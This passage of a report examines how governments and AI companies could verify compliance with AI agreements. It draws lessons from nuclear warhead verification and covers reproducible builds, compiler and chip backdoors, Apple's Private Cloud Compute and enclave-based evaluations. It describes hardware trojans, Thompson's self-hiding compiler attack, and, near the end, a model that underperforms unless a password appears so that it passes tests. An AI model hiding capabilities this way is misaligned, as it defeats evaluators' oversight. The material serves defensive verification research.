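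4. The inspectors take their copy apart in their own laboratory and check that it matches the design.
5. Both parties test the copy they are going to use, at the host's site, with tests they have negotiated beforehand.
6. They use it on the warheads.

Duplicates are needed because a device that has measured a warhead may contain secrets, so the host will not let it leave. The inspectors instead take home a copy that has never been near a warhead, which they are free to destroy. The host does not know which copy they will choose, so if it rigs one, it risks giving them the evidence. The number of copies the inspectors need to examine is a statistical question, and the same is true for AI devices.

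The parties share the design of the equipment but not their methods for examining it. An inspector may X-ray a circuit board or reconstruct a chip layer by layer, and a host that doesn't know which to expect will find it harder to prepare a fake.

In an earlier paper, *Random Selection as a Confidence-Building Tool*, MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues warned that random selection does not solve every problem. Inspectors can learn about the copy in use by examining the other copy only if the two remain identical. The copy in use stays in the host's building, perhaps far from the border, and the host might alter it there. The group suggested building large instruments from modules, such as a neutron detector made of six slabs, so that inspectors could take home one slab instead of the whole machine. But the modules can't be too small, because small parts are easier to swap unnoticed.

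The procedure is also expensive, because somebody has to pay for the extra copies and keep track of them all. In 2012 the Los Alamos group described the joint design work as only partially tested, and according to Kütt and Glaser, nobody built a prototype of the measurement system for which the group had planned it.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

The first major joint project was about measuring the size of nuclear explosions. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but a dispute over how to measure the explosions delayed ratification for years. The American government wanted to use CORRTEX, a method in which a team lowers a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the size of the explosion.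 The other method was to record seismic waves from far away. This required much less access, but successive American presidents considered it too uncertain.

On May 30, 1988, the two governments signed an agreement in Moscow to try both methods on real explosions. Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada on August 17, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on September 14. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*, each side was to test both methods and share its data. On the day of the second explosion, the White House announced that CORRTEX had proved effective and non-intrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). The White House had favored CORRTEX all along, so its judgment was not neutral, but the Soviet government also accepted the method. The treaty entered into force in 1990 with rules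 for both methods.

The two sides planned the experiment together. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough* recounts that each team brought its own instruments rather than building a shared device. The treaty kept this arrangement, letting the visiting side install and operate its own equipment and letting the host inspect every component first.

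Secrecy was a concern here too, since a cable so close to a bomb might pick up more than the size of the explosion. The Los Angeles Times reported that the two explosions were also meant to show that each side could check compliance without learning the other's unrelated secrets. This was still an easier problem than checking a warhead, because the treaty required each side to let the other measure the size of its larger explosions. The instruments therefore didn't need to conceal that measurement from the people reading them.

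Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, thought the most important result was the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists, according to the center's *Joint Verification Experiment*. Many of the later joint projects grew out of these contacts.

### The Trilateral Initiative

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material around the world, took on the harder problem of verifying plutonium in forms that would reveal secrets to an inspector. The two countries had surplus weapons plutonium, some of it still in such forms, and wanted the agency to confirm that the surplus stayed out of weapons for good.

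According to *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021), if the agency had brought its own equipment, the host would have examined it using undisclosed methods, and the agency would then have had to make sure that the host hadn't tampered with it. If the host rejected the equipment, it might have refused to say why, or even to give it back. The parties therefore agreed that all three would take part in designing, making and testing the equipment.

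Fifteen specialists from the three parties set out the design in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, by Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001). The device, known as the AVNG, answers three questions:

- Does the container hold plutonium?
- Is the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1, as in material made for weapons?
- Is the mass of plutonium above an agreed threshold?

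The device uses a gamma-ray detector to answer the first two questions. It estimates the mass by combining the gamma-ray data with a count of the neutrons the plutonium emits. The specification calls for simple computers that have no hard drives and run software from read-only memory chips.

The device has two modes. In open mode, the inspectors measure plutonium that is not secret and can see all the raw data. In secure mode, they see only the lights, and if anybody opens the cabinet, a separate circuit cuts the power, which erases the measurements. The circuit sends no signal to the measuring computers, so their software cannot directly detect which mode is in use. This is meant to stop a host from rigging the device to work correctly in tests but give false results in inspections. It does not entirely rule that out, because the test samples could differ from the secret material, and hidden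 code might identify them by their radiation.

American specialists built two early prototypes. They demonstrated the first at Los Alamos in June 1999, and the second, which checked six properties, the following summer. Both had intermittent faults that appeared in secure mode but not in open mode, and the engineers lost a lot of time tracing them because the barrier hid the diagnostic data from them as well. Langner and colleagues suggested giving the host a private display of error codes, with a connection that only carried information out of the device so that the host could not use it to tamper with the device.

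The initiative ended in 2002, and the agency never checked any plutonium under it. According to Thomas Shea, who had run the agency's office for the project, the new leaders of both countries decided to "end the effort, call it a success, and walk away". The parties had not settled how to authenticate the equipment and had no official cost estimate, though an unofficial one was $10 million a year.

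Russian and American laboratories continued to work on the AVNG anyway. They demonstrated a prototype in 2009 that satisfied Russian security officials, which was good progress toward certification, the host's test of the device. The IAEA had not yet authenticated it and would still have had to do so before any real use.

Mayhew mainly blames politics, and thinks the parties could probably have solved the remaining problems with more time. Kütt and Glaser put more weight on the electronics, noting that after almost thirty years of research by several countries, no information barrier had satisfied both a host and an inspector. Both explanations could be true. Mayhew's suggests that engineers should have equipment ready before governments want it, while Kütt and Glaser's suggests that an earlier start would not have been enough without a different kind of device.

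### The UK-Norway Initiative

Britain and Norway began working together in 2007. They were allies, but it was the first time a country with nuclear weapons and one without had tried to develop this kind of verification together. The Norwegian engineers could not legally learn anything that would help make a weapon, so the team had to design an information barrier without discussing warhead secrets. That made it possible to publish the work. Kütt and Glaser report that the software and circuit diagrams are freely available, which makes the device an example of both joint and public development.

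The team's first prototype detected cobalt-60, a radioactive metal that stood in for weapons material. The second, a battery-powered unit made from standard commercial components, checks whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 in a sample is above a threshold. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the team tested the unit in the autumn of 2012 at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, on samples containing hundreds of grams of plutonium. The team then improved the analysis and tested the unit again in 2014 on internationally recognised standard samples.

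They also wrote the software twice to see which version would be easier to authenticate. One version is in Ada, a fairly readable programming language, but a separate program called a compiler has to translate it into instructions for the chip, so an inspector who approves the Ada code also has to trust the compiler. The other is in assembly language, which is tedious to read but corresponds closely to the chip's instructions.

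By 2015 the device could confirm weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but the two governments stressed that it was a research tool and would be difficult to use in a real inspection. Their exercises had shown some of the difficulties. In December 2010 Norwegians played the inspectors at a site belonging to Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. For security reasons, their hosts would not give them plans of the building or explain how the warhead container was made. Without this information, even a perfect device would not have helped the inspectors much. They could not rule out that the host would fool the detector, and they left without a suitable plan for using it.

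The two governments also distinguished trust, a belief about the other side's intentions, from confidence, which rests on evidence. They warned that inspectors who get to know their hosts may mistake one for the other. The friendships that Mikhailov valued carry this risk. Engineers on a joint team need to get along without checking each other's work any less carefully.

### A device built from 1970s electronics

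Most designers of information barriers agreed that the devices should be simple, but most built complicated ones. Kütt and Glaser list an American system with five computers and a successor that ran a version of Windows XP. They also include their own first attempt, from 2015, which ran open software on a circuit board with a proprietary processor. A modern processor has billions of transistors, and it is very hard to show that none of them forms a hidden switch.

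For their next device they chose the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that powered early home computers. It has only 4,237 transistors and is extremely slow by modern standards, so there is little room to hide anything. They also chose it because enthusiasts have photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit and built a large working copy from separate transistors.

The other reason to trust the chip is that it dates from the 1970s, before anybody had designed an information barrier. To subvert a warhead inspection through it, someone would have had to plant a flaw then that would work with software not yet written and go unnoticed for more than forty years. A modern chip doesn't offer this assurance, because its manufacturer may know what customers will use it for.

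Kütt and Glaser connected a standard radiation detector to an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s, using two circuit cards that they designed and published. The computer records 262,144 gamma rays, which would take two or three minutes in a typical inspection, and sorts them by energy into 12 bands. It then compares the count in each band, M, with the count in the template, T, by adding up (M − T)² / T over all 12 bands. If the template has 10,000 counts in a band, chance will usually change the count by about 100, which adds roughly 1 to the total. A real difference of 500 counts would add 25. They set the limit for a match at a total of 100, but in practice the parties would negotiate it.

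The genuine item was cobalt-60, and the fake was the same cobalt with a weak caesium-137 source added. After 150 measurements of each, their scores were clearly separate. In another test, the old computer recorded a spectrum essentially as well as a modern commercial system. The whole program is about 4,000 bytes, so one person could read all of it.

This shows that a very simple computer can handle the measurement, but not yet that the whole device is trustworthy. Kütt and Glaser used small laboratory sources instead of weapons material, and nobody tried to cheat. The cards contain newer parts, including the converter that turns the detector's signal into numbers, and a host who rigged the converter could feed false data to an untampered processor. The chip's age also needs checking, because the 6502 is still in production. Kütt and Glaser suggest comparing chips with the known circuit under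 an X-ray microscope, or finding a way to confirm when they were made.

### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

The conflict between host and inspector is much the same for AI. A company and a foreign government could use the Los Alamos procedure for the network tap almost unchanged. They would design the tap together, the company would certify a batch, and the government would pick some to install and others to take apart. Chinese and Western researchers have started to look at such precedents, for example in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026).

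Recomputation can also have a counterpart to the information barrier, if the trusted machine reports only whether the results match. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose doing this in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, which they call "a tall order". The whole data centre would in effect be an information barrier. Limits on questions matter here too, because a government that could choose any comparison might learn about the model from the answers.

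Two problems are easier to solve for AI than for warheads. A warhead template is secret and needs protection, whereas a hash identifies an AI model exactly and reveals practically nothing about its weights. Realistic test material is also easier to find. The AVNG's designers could not show inspectors samples that truly represented the secret plutonium, but anyone can test an AI verification tool on a large model with public weights, which works in much the same way as a secret one.

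In other ways AI is harder to verify. Plutonium always emits the same gamma rays, though its owner can shield it or put other material next to it. A computation has no fixed signature, and an operator can change its power use or network traffic by rewriting the software. Krawec (2026) assessed 24 of the IAEA's tools in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* and found that many depend on measuring nuclear material. Others do have an AI equivalent, such as a full inventory of a site, which would cover chips and servers instead of plutonium. Krawec rates the feasibility of such an inventory as low for now, because no international body has the power to demand it.

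A warhead also stays the same for years, so the parties can agree on a threshold and store the software on a chip that nobody can rewrite. AI companies change their models and software all the time, so a tap with permanent software would soon be out of date. A tap that accepts updates, however, gives both sides a new way to interfere with it. Better training methods can also make an agreed limit on computing power obsolete, and Scher and Thiergart expect companies to get better at spreading a single training run across many small sites.

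The amount of data is another obstacle to copying Kütt and Glaser's approach. At the expected rate, their computer reads about 2,000 bytes a second, one for each gamma ray. A network cable that carries 400 gigabits a second, a common speed in AI data centres, delivers 25 million times as much, so the tap will need modern chips. Old or very simple processors might still do some jobs, such as recording a power meter that takes two readings a second. Scher and Thiergart favor another simple measure, restricting the connections between groups of chips. The groups could still send answers to users but could not exchange the much larger amounts of data needed to train a model together. Inspectors could check those connections without seeing any of the company's code.

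The secrets differ as well. An information barrier for warheads holds secret radiation measurements for a few minutes and then erases them, and someone who stole them would still have to build the warhead. A machine that recomputes an AI company's work has to hold the model's weights, which a thief could copy and run straight away. The tap would also run continuously for years in the company's building, whereas nuclear inspectors planned to bring out their device for a visit and then seal it up again. The government would therefore have to keep confirming that the tap was still the device both sides had approved.

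## Checking that the installed device matches the published design

The government can learn from the tap's published code what the tap is supposed to do, but not what the copy in the company's data centre actually does. The British staff who examined Huawei's source code had this problem.

There are several steps between the published code and a working tap, and someone could interfere with any of them:

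1. Programmers write source code, which reviewers can read.
2. A compiler translates the source code into a binary, the long string of instructions that a processor runs.
3. When the tap starts, its firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware, loads the binary.
4. The tap's chips carry out the instructions.

Each step depends on the ones after it. Rigged firmware can load a different binary from the one the parties approved, and a rigged chip can misbehave while running the approved binary. The parties therefore need to check every step, and the checks become harder and more expensive from software to hardware.

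### Rebuilding the binary from source code

Compiling the published source code again and comparing the result with the installed binary is the obvious check, but the two usually differ even if everyone is honest. Compilers often put the date or a folder name into the binary, and they may process files in whatever order the disk lists them. Any resulting difference changes the hash, and it is very hard to show that two long binaries with small differences do the same thing.

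A reproducible build removes this variation, so the same source code, compiler and settings always give the same binary. According to *Lila* (2026), members of Debian, a volunteer project that produces a version of Linux, launched an effort in 2015 to spread the practice. For the tap, the company and the government could each compile the published code on their own machines. If both results have the same hash as the tap's binary, that binary came from the code they both read. Anyone adding a backdoor at this step would have to interfere with both sides' machines.

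Both sides have to start from the files that the reviewers read, since rebuilding xz Utils from its infected release package would only have reproduced the backdoor. They also need to know which compiler and settings to use. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) therefore calls a binary verifiable only if an outsider who starts with the published binary can recover enough information to rebuild it.

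Much ordinary software already meets the basic standard. *Nix* (2026) cites a study of over 700,000 packages from Nix, a system that records everything that goes into a build. Between 69% and 91% of the packages released from 2017 to 2023 were bit-for-bit reproducible, and the trend was upward.

Confidential computing is far behind, although it needs reproducible builds more. The hash in an attestation means little unless the government can connect it to source code. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, tried to make that connection for 115 programs and services that use confidential computing, and succeeded for ten. For 88, the developers had not published the source code, or had published nothing to compare a build with. Of the other 27, the researchers reproduced seven from public instructions and three with the developers' help. Ten of the 12 developers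 they interviewed said that reproducibility was not a priority or that they did not consider it at all.

Most of these failures happened because developers published too little, which a project that wanted to convince suspicious governments could easily avoid. But 17 of the 27 programs with published source code also failed. Wilde and colleagues found some familiar causes, such as dates in the binary. They also found that developers sometimes compile secret material into a program, so outsiders can't reproduce it. The tap's designers could avoid this by loading its keys separately, after both sides have checked the binary.

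If developers cannot make a build reproducible, they can run the compiler under confidential computing and have the chip sign a statement that links the source code to the binary. *Kettle* (2026) presents these "attested builds" as a way to show that the builder was honest, which a precise list of the build's inputs cannot do. However, a government that distrusts the chip's maker would gain little from the signature.

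### Compilers that hide backdoors

Rebuilding also depends on an honest compiler. If the company and the government use the same rigged compiler, they will get the same rigged binary and their hashes will match. Reading the compiler's source code may not help, because compilers are programs too, and programmers usually compile each new version with the previous one. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984), a creator of the Unix operating system, explained how an attacker could exploit this:

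1. Add code to the compiler that recognises the program for logging in and, while compiling it, inserts a secret password that always works.
2. Add code that recognises the compiler's own source code and, while compiling it, inserts both additions again.
3. Compile this version once, install the resulting binary, and delete both additions from the source code.

The source code of the compiler and the login program is now clean, but every compiler built with the rigged binary will also be rigged. Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", and expected similar tricks in firmware or hardware to be even harder to find. The idea for the attack came from an Air Force study of an earlier operating system. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) reports that Thompson also tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs,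 which never noticed.

Wheeler's paper develops a reply that the programmer Henry Spencer had outlined in 1998, which is to test the compiler with an unrelated one. Call the suspect compiler's binary A, its source code s, and the unrelated compiler T. The test goes like this:

1. Compile s with A and check that the result is A. This confirms that A can reproduce itself, but not that it is honest.
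2. Compile s with T, and call the result B. Its instructions will differ from A's, because T translates differently, but B should do the same job because it came from the same source code.
3. Compile s with B, and call the result C. If A is honest, A and B translate s in the same way, so C should be identical to A.

If C matches A, then A contains nothing that is missing from s, unless T hides the same backdoor. If they differ, the cause could be a backdoor or an innocent fault. T may be slow or even contain other backdoors, as long as they don't affect this test. Wheeler's dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), gives a formal proof of the method and demonstrates it on four compilers, including GCC, which compiles much of the world's open-source software.

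The method suits parties who distrust each other, because they don't have to agree on which compiler to trust. For T, the company can use a compiler it trusts, and the government can repeat the test with one its own engineers wrote. An attacker would have to plant compatible backdoors in both.

Another reply is to avoid relying on an existing compiler. Engineers start with a program small enough to check by hand, use it to build a slightly more capable one, and repeat until they have a modern compiler. Bressers (2026), in *Trusting your computing with Lance and Anton*, interviewed two engineers who have built a version of Linux this way, starting from about 186 bytes of machine code. They say that independent builders get identical results for every binary. They run a hosting company that sells this kind of assurance, but other people can check their claim by repeating the builds. For a very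 small program, it may be easier to avoid compilers altogether, as the British-Norwegian team did when it wrote one version of its detector software in assembly language.

### Public logs of released versions

A vendor could give reviewers a binary that matches the published design and send a different one to a single data centre. The vendor's digital signature would be valid on both. A public log makes this harder to hide. The vendor adds the hash of every release to a list that anyone can read, and each tap accepts only software that appears on the list.

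The vendor must not be able to edit the list without detection. The usual method is to hash the entries in pairs, then hash those hashes in pairs, and so on until a single hash summarises the whole list. Removing or changing an old entry would change that hash. To prove that a release is on a list of a million entries, the vendor needs to supply only about 20 hashes, because 2^20 is roughly a million. The company and the government can compare their summary hashes to check that the vendor is showing them the same list.

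If a vendor releases a binary with a backdoor, a log permanently records the release but does not prevent it. Somebody still has to rebuild each release and compare the hashes.

### Firmware and open roots of trust

The government still needs to know which binary the installed tap has loaded. With attestation, firmware calculates the hash, so malicious firmware could load one binary and report the hash of another. To prevent this, each piece of software on a well-designed chip hashes the next piece before starting it. The first piece is usually a small program that the factory writes permanently into the chip. The root of trust is the part of the chip that begins this process and protects its signing key.

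No earlier software can check the first program a chip runs at startup. Baker and colleagues compare this problem to Thompson's compiler, because malicious firmware could leave itself out of its own report. They suggest taking some chips apart and reading the memory that stores the startup program. Doing this for all of a chip's firmware would be a lot of work, but the startup program is small.

OpenTitan and Caliptra are the best-known open designs for a root of trust. OpenTitan, which Google and several partners launched in 2019, is a complete security chip with its own processor, encryption circuits, random number generator and protected memory for keys. It can check a machine's firmware before the main processor runs it. Anyone can read OpenTitan's circuit design and firmware, but the finished chip's physical layout depends on the manufacturer's proprietary component library, and parts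 such as the memory are also proprietary.

Caliptra goes inside a larger chip, such as an AI chip. It hashes the firmware that the chip loads at startup and signs the result with a key that it protects. The design does not cover the circuits that do the AI calculations, the memory connections or the rest of the chip's firmware. If the rest of the firmware is closed, Caliptra can show which version the chip has loaded, but the government cannot find out what that version does. According to Baker and colleagues, the verifier would also have to confirm that an open root of trust is properly connected to the rest of the chip and is not a decoy.

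Current AI chips are mostly closed. Nvidia, for example, keeps the H100's circuit design secret and releases its firmware mainly as signed binaries. It designed the chip before the Caliptra project became public. The H100 has about 80 billion transistors, almost 19 million times as many as the 1970s processor that Kütt and Glaser used. When the security firm CENSUS examined confidential computing on an H100 in Google's cloud, it checked the components with attestation services from Nvidia and Intel, so a government that did the same would still be relying on the vendors.

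For a separate device like the tap, the parties could use an OpenTitan chip and avoid most of these closed parts. They would still have to check that the factory made the chip they ordered.

### Altering a chip in the factory

A factory makes transistors by adding small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to regions of silicon, and the choice of dopant determines how each region conducts electricity. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) showed that a factory could sabotage a chip by changing only the dopants in a few transistors, so that those transistors always give the same output. The wires and the shapes of the components stay the same, so optical inspection, which compares pictures of the chip with its layout, can miss the change.

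They applied this to the design of the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, which produces 128-bit numbers. By setting most of the generator's internal values to constants, they could make its output depend on only 32 random bits. An attacker would then have to try about 4 billion possibilities, which is easy for a computer, instead of 2^128. The output still passed NIST's tests for randomness, and the altered circuit passed the chip's built-in test because it produced the expected checksum.

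A chip like this would undermine the commitments described earlier, which rely on a random number to keep the company's log secret. If the government knew how the random number generator had been altered, it could test each guess at the log's contents with every number the generator could produce.

At the time, Becker and colleagues knew of no real case of a maliciously altered chip. Changes like theirs can also be detected. In *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) stripped a chip with similar changes down to the layer just above the transistors and could see the different dopants with an electron microscope. The inspectors would have to photograph that layer as well as the wiring, and it could take up to 16 times as many images as a layer of metal wiring.

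However, electron microscopes can miss other changes. Engineers build most of a digital chip from a library of standard cells, each of which performs a simple operation. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) compared cells from four manufacturing processes in images taken from the back of the chip. All four libraries had cells that look almost or exactly the same but do opposite things, such as passing a signal on unchanged or reversing it. By swapping such cells, the researchers designed a backdoor that gives a program forbidden privileges on Ibex, the open processor core that OpenTitan uses.

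The problem was worst in the process with the smallest features, 28 nanometres. Current AI chips use much finer processes, which the study did not cover. Better imaging might distinguish some of the lookalike cells, and designers can avoid using them with little effect on size or speed. The designers of a tap could do this from the start, but it is too late for the buyers of a finished AI chip. Dorschel and colleagues also assumed that the attacker could only swap one standard cell for another, while a fully malicious factory could make other changes too.

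Electrical tests do not destroy the chip, so inspectors could test every one. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) describes tests that compare a chip's measurements with those of a known good chip or with the normal range for its type. These tests are worse than imaging at showing which circuit someone has added. They also need a trustworthy reference, which the parties may not have if every chip came from the same suspect factory.

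### Finding backdoors in large numbers of chips

Baker and colleagues propose combining disclosure of the design with destructive inspection of a random sample:

1. The designer discloses the relevant parts of the design, in public or confidentially.
2. Inspectors pick chips at random, strip them layer by layer and photograph each layer with an electron microscope.
3. They check that the images match the disclosed layout, and that the layout matches the circuit the designer described.
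4. They look for backdoors and other flaws in the circuit itself, since a factory can faithfully make a malicious design.

A modern chip can have up to 100 layers with features a few nanometres wide, so photographing the layers one at a time could be too slow to be useful. To speed this up, inspectors could strip 100 copies to different depths and photograph all the layers at once, use microscopes with many beams, or examine only the part of the chip that handles security. The first two options need more equipment, and the first also destroys more chips. Baker and colleagues regard this kind of inspection as technically ambitious. It may also require companies to reveal valuable designs, although the researchers cite reports that thieves have already taken much of the leading chip designs.

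The number of devices to take apart depends on how many the other side might have altered. Suppose the company delivers 50 taps and has altered 5 of them. There are C(50,5) = 2,118,760 possible sets of 5 altered taps. If the government takes apart 10 taps at random, it misses all the altered ones only if they are among the other 40, which is true of C(40,5) = 658,008 of those sets. The chance of finding at least one is therefore 1 − C(40,5)/C(50,5), or about 69%. If the government takes apart 20, the chance is about 93%.

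This assumes that inspectors always recognise an altered tap when they take it apart. If they recognise each one only half the time, the chances fall to about 42% and 68%. If the company made a change that the inspectors' microscope cannot show, taking apart all 50 taps would find nothing. The calculation also assumes that the company cannot predict the government's choice or alter the remaining taps afterwards.

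Sampling is less likely to find an altered device when fewer devices have been altered. If only one of the 50 taps is bad, taking apart 10 gives a 20% chance of finding it. This may be acceptable to the government, because one bad tap can hide only the traffic that passes through it. A single bad tap is a greater risk to the company, because it could be enough to leak the model's weights. Sampling is therefore better suited to authentication than to certification, and the company would want other protection, such as limits on what any tap can send out.

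If a large share of a data centre's AI chips have been altered, the number inspectors need to take apart hardly depends on the size of the data centre. If 10% are altered, taking apart 29 gives a 95% chance of finding one, whether there are 10,000 chips or a million. If only one in a thousand is altered, inspectors need to take apart about 3,000 for the same chance.

Since no inspection is perfect, Baker and colleagues recommend using several kinds of evidence. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could check compliance on its own if governments fully developed it:

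- security features built into AI chips
- network taps
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

A backdoor in an AI chip could defeat its built-in security features, but a tap or sensor would still measure the chip from outside. The parties can also design the taps and sensors to be easy to inspect, or each use their own chips instead of sharing them. The last three layers depend on people and need less new technology, but it is unclear how well they would work against a state that wanted to hide something. Baker and colleagues expect that it will be possible to evade the technical layers until much more research is done.

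### What outsiders can check in Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple already uses several of these checks in Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple promises to use each request only to answer it, to delete it afterwards, and to prevent even its own staff from reading it. Here, Apple acts as the prover and its users act as the verifier.

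Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which introduced the service in 2024, describes a public log in which Apple lists the hash of all the software that runs on the servers. Apple publishes the binaries within 90 days. A user's device sends a request only to servers whose attestation matches a release in the log. Before sealing each server, Apple takes detailed images of its components, and an outside observer monitors further checks when the server reaches the data centre.

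Outsiders can run a slightly modified version of the published software on a Mac and look for flaws. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, they can also read the source code of some important components, including the one that checks attestations. Apple offers up to $1 million for the most serious flaws. It also publishes an independent auditor's quarterly reports on how Apple sets up and protects the servers, but the auditor gives no opinion on the AI service itself.

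Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, point out that outsiders cannot rebuild the binaries because Apple has not released all the source code and does not offer reproducible builds. To see how the service behaved in practice, they altered the tokens that a device sends to show it is allowed to use the service. Apple's published source code checks the signature on one of these tokens, but the servers still answered when the researchers replaced the signature with zeros, so the check was apparently turned off.

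Someone who read only the published source code would have wrongly concluded that the servers checked the signature. This flaw did not expose anyone's data, and an attacker would still have needed a second, valid token to use the service.

| Question | What an outsider can confirm | What an outsider cannot confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Which software has Apple released? | The log lists each release, and the published binaries match the hashes | What is in a new release before Apple publishes the binary, which can take 90 days |
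| What does the software do? | How the binaries behave in tests, and what the released source code says | That the binaries came from that source code |
| What is a particular server running? | The server has signed a statement that matches the log | That the chip is honest, and that Apple certifies only genuine servers |
| Has anyone altered the hardware? | Apple has described its checks and uses an outside observer | That the chips match their design, because outsiders cannot take sample servers apart |
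| Does Apple delete the requests? | The published software contains steps to delete them | That a working server has deleted a particular request |

The user's device, which checks the attestation, also runs Apple's software. Dittmar and colleagues had to reverse-engineer part of that software to confirm that it followed the published procedure. A government that relied on a similar system would want to write its own checking software. It would also have to consider attacks that extract secrets from confidential computing hardware.

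In June 2026, Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, where it uses Nvidia's AI chips, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a permanent record of all the hardware involved. For components that could leak users' data, attestation depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so one dishonest vendor should not be able to fake the result alone. Apple still decides which software its devices will accept. Nvidia, Intel and Google are also all American companies, so using independent vendors would do little to reassure a Chinese official who feared that Washington could pressure all of them.

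## Protecting secrets when the tool's design is public

Apple's service only has to protect the user's secrets, because Apple sends nothing private in return. In an inspection, both sides have secrets to protect. Suppose the foreign government will approve the company's model only after testing whether it helps people make biological weapons. The company will not share the model's weights with the government, which will not share its test questions either.

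Harack and colleagues would still make the hardware, the checking code and the procedures public as far as possible. The data that the two sides feed in has to stay private: the company's weights, training data and customers' messages, and at least some of the government's test questions.

### Why the verifier needs privacy too

A company that knows the test questions can train its model to pass, and it can also train on them by accident. If the government sends its questions through the company's ordinary online service, the company receives them in readable form, and they may later end up in training data that nobody checks. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) cite a 2024 study of 31 models that, as they read it, found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half. They also cite research showing that leaked questions raise a model's score and that larger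 models gain more.

The company can promise not to record the questions, and evaluators have relied on such promises for years, but a foreign government would have no way to check that the promise was kept. The government could keep its questions secret by running the model on its own machines, but it would need the weights. As far as Trask and colleagues know, no outside evaluator has ever received a leading model's weights in order to keep a test secret.

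Questions can also reveal what the government knows. Harack and colleagues give the example of a verifier that compares its own intelligence estimates with a rival's declaration about its power grid. If the rival sees the estimates, it learns how good the intelligence is.

### A confidential evaluation, step by step

In a well-known cryptography puzzle, two millionaires want to find out who is richer without telling each other how much money they have. One solution is a short program that takes two numbers, outputs who is richer and erases everything. If both millionaires have read the program and are sure that a sealed machine is running only that program, they can safely type in their numbers.

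Confidential computing is a way to build the sealed machine. The protected area inside it is called an enclave. For the biological weapons test, the procedure would go roughly like this:

1. The company and the government agree on what the test should measure, what result may leave the enclave and who receives it. One of them supplies or rents the machine, which lets that party switch it off but gives it no other special power.
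2. Each side gives the other a mock version of its secret. The government might supply invented questions in the right format, and the company a stand-in model that accepts the same commands. Engineers can then write and try out the test code without the real data.
3. Both sides read the code and approve it. The enclave will not run anything that only one of them has approved.
4. The machine starts up, and the chip attests to its software. Each side checks the signature and compares the hashes with the ones it expects. It also sends a fresh random number that has to appear in the signed reply, so that nobody can pass off an old reply as a new one.
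5. The enclave creates a new pair of keys and includes the public one in the signed reply. The company uses it to set up an encrypted connection and send the weights, and the government does the same with its questions.
6. The code puts the questions to the model, scores the answers and releases the agreed result.
7. The enclave shuts down. The chip made a temporary key to encrypt the enclave's memory, and it destroys that key, so anything left in memory is unreadable.

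The comparison in step 4 depends on reproducible builds. The software also has to be unusually minimal. An administrator who could log in remotely after the chip had signed the hashes could change the program, so engineers remove remote login, along with the keyboard and screen.

Step 3 is awkward if the code is secret. A company's code for running its model may contain valuable tricks, and the government may want to hide how it scores answers. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. These are simple operations from public software libraries, such as adding two tables of numbers, and none of them can send data over a network. A separate program checks that the hidden parts obey the rule. The government can then be fairly confident that code it cannot read will not send its questions anywhere.

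However, the rule does not stop a company from hiding a trick in the blacked-out code. Harack and colleagues describe a model that performs badly unless the request contains a password, so it seems harmless in a test but is dangerous afterwards. Someone reading the full code might notice the trick, but if it consists only of ordinary arithmetic, it could sit in a blacked-out section and still satisfy the approved list. The government therefore learns less from a good result as the company hides more code.

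### The pilot with Anthropic and the UK institute

OpenMined had already used its privacy software to let outside researchers study data held by the video platform Dailymotion, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025). In 2024 it tried the enclave procedure with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues write in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that, to their knowledge, this was the first practical test of an Nvidia H100 enclave for AI evaluation across two organisations.

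Neither organisation used real secrets. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, for the institute's confidential questions. Each organisation ran a server that held its own data and a mock version of it. The enclave was in Microsoft's cloud, on a third machine that combined the H100 with an AMD processor. A researcher wrote the test code using the mock data, people at both organisations reviewed and approved it, and the servers sent GPT-2 and the five rows to the enclave over encrypted connections. Only the researcher who had started the test received the result.

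Writing and approving the computation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. Some found the technical detail excessive and wanted something like the padlock icon that browsers show for a secure website.

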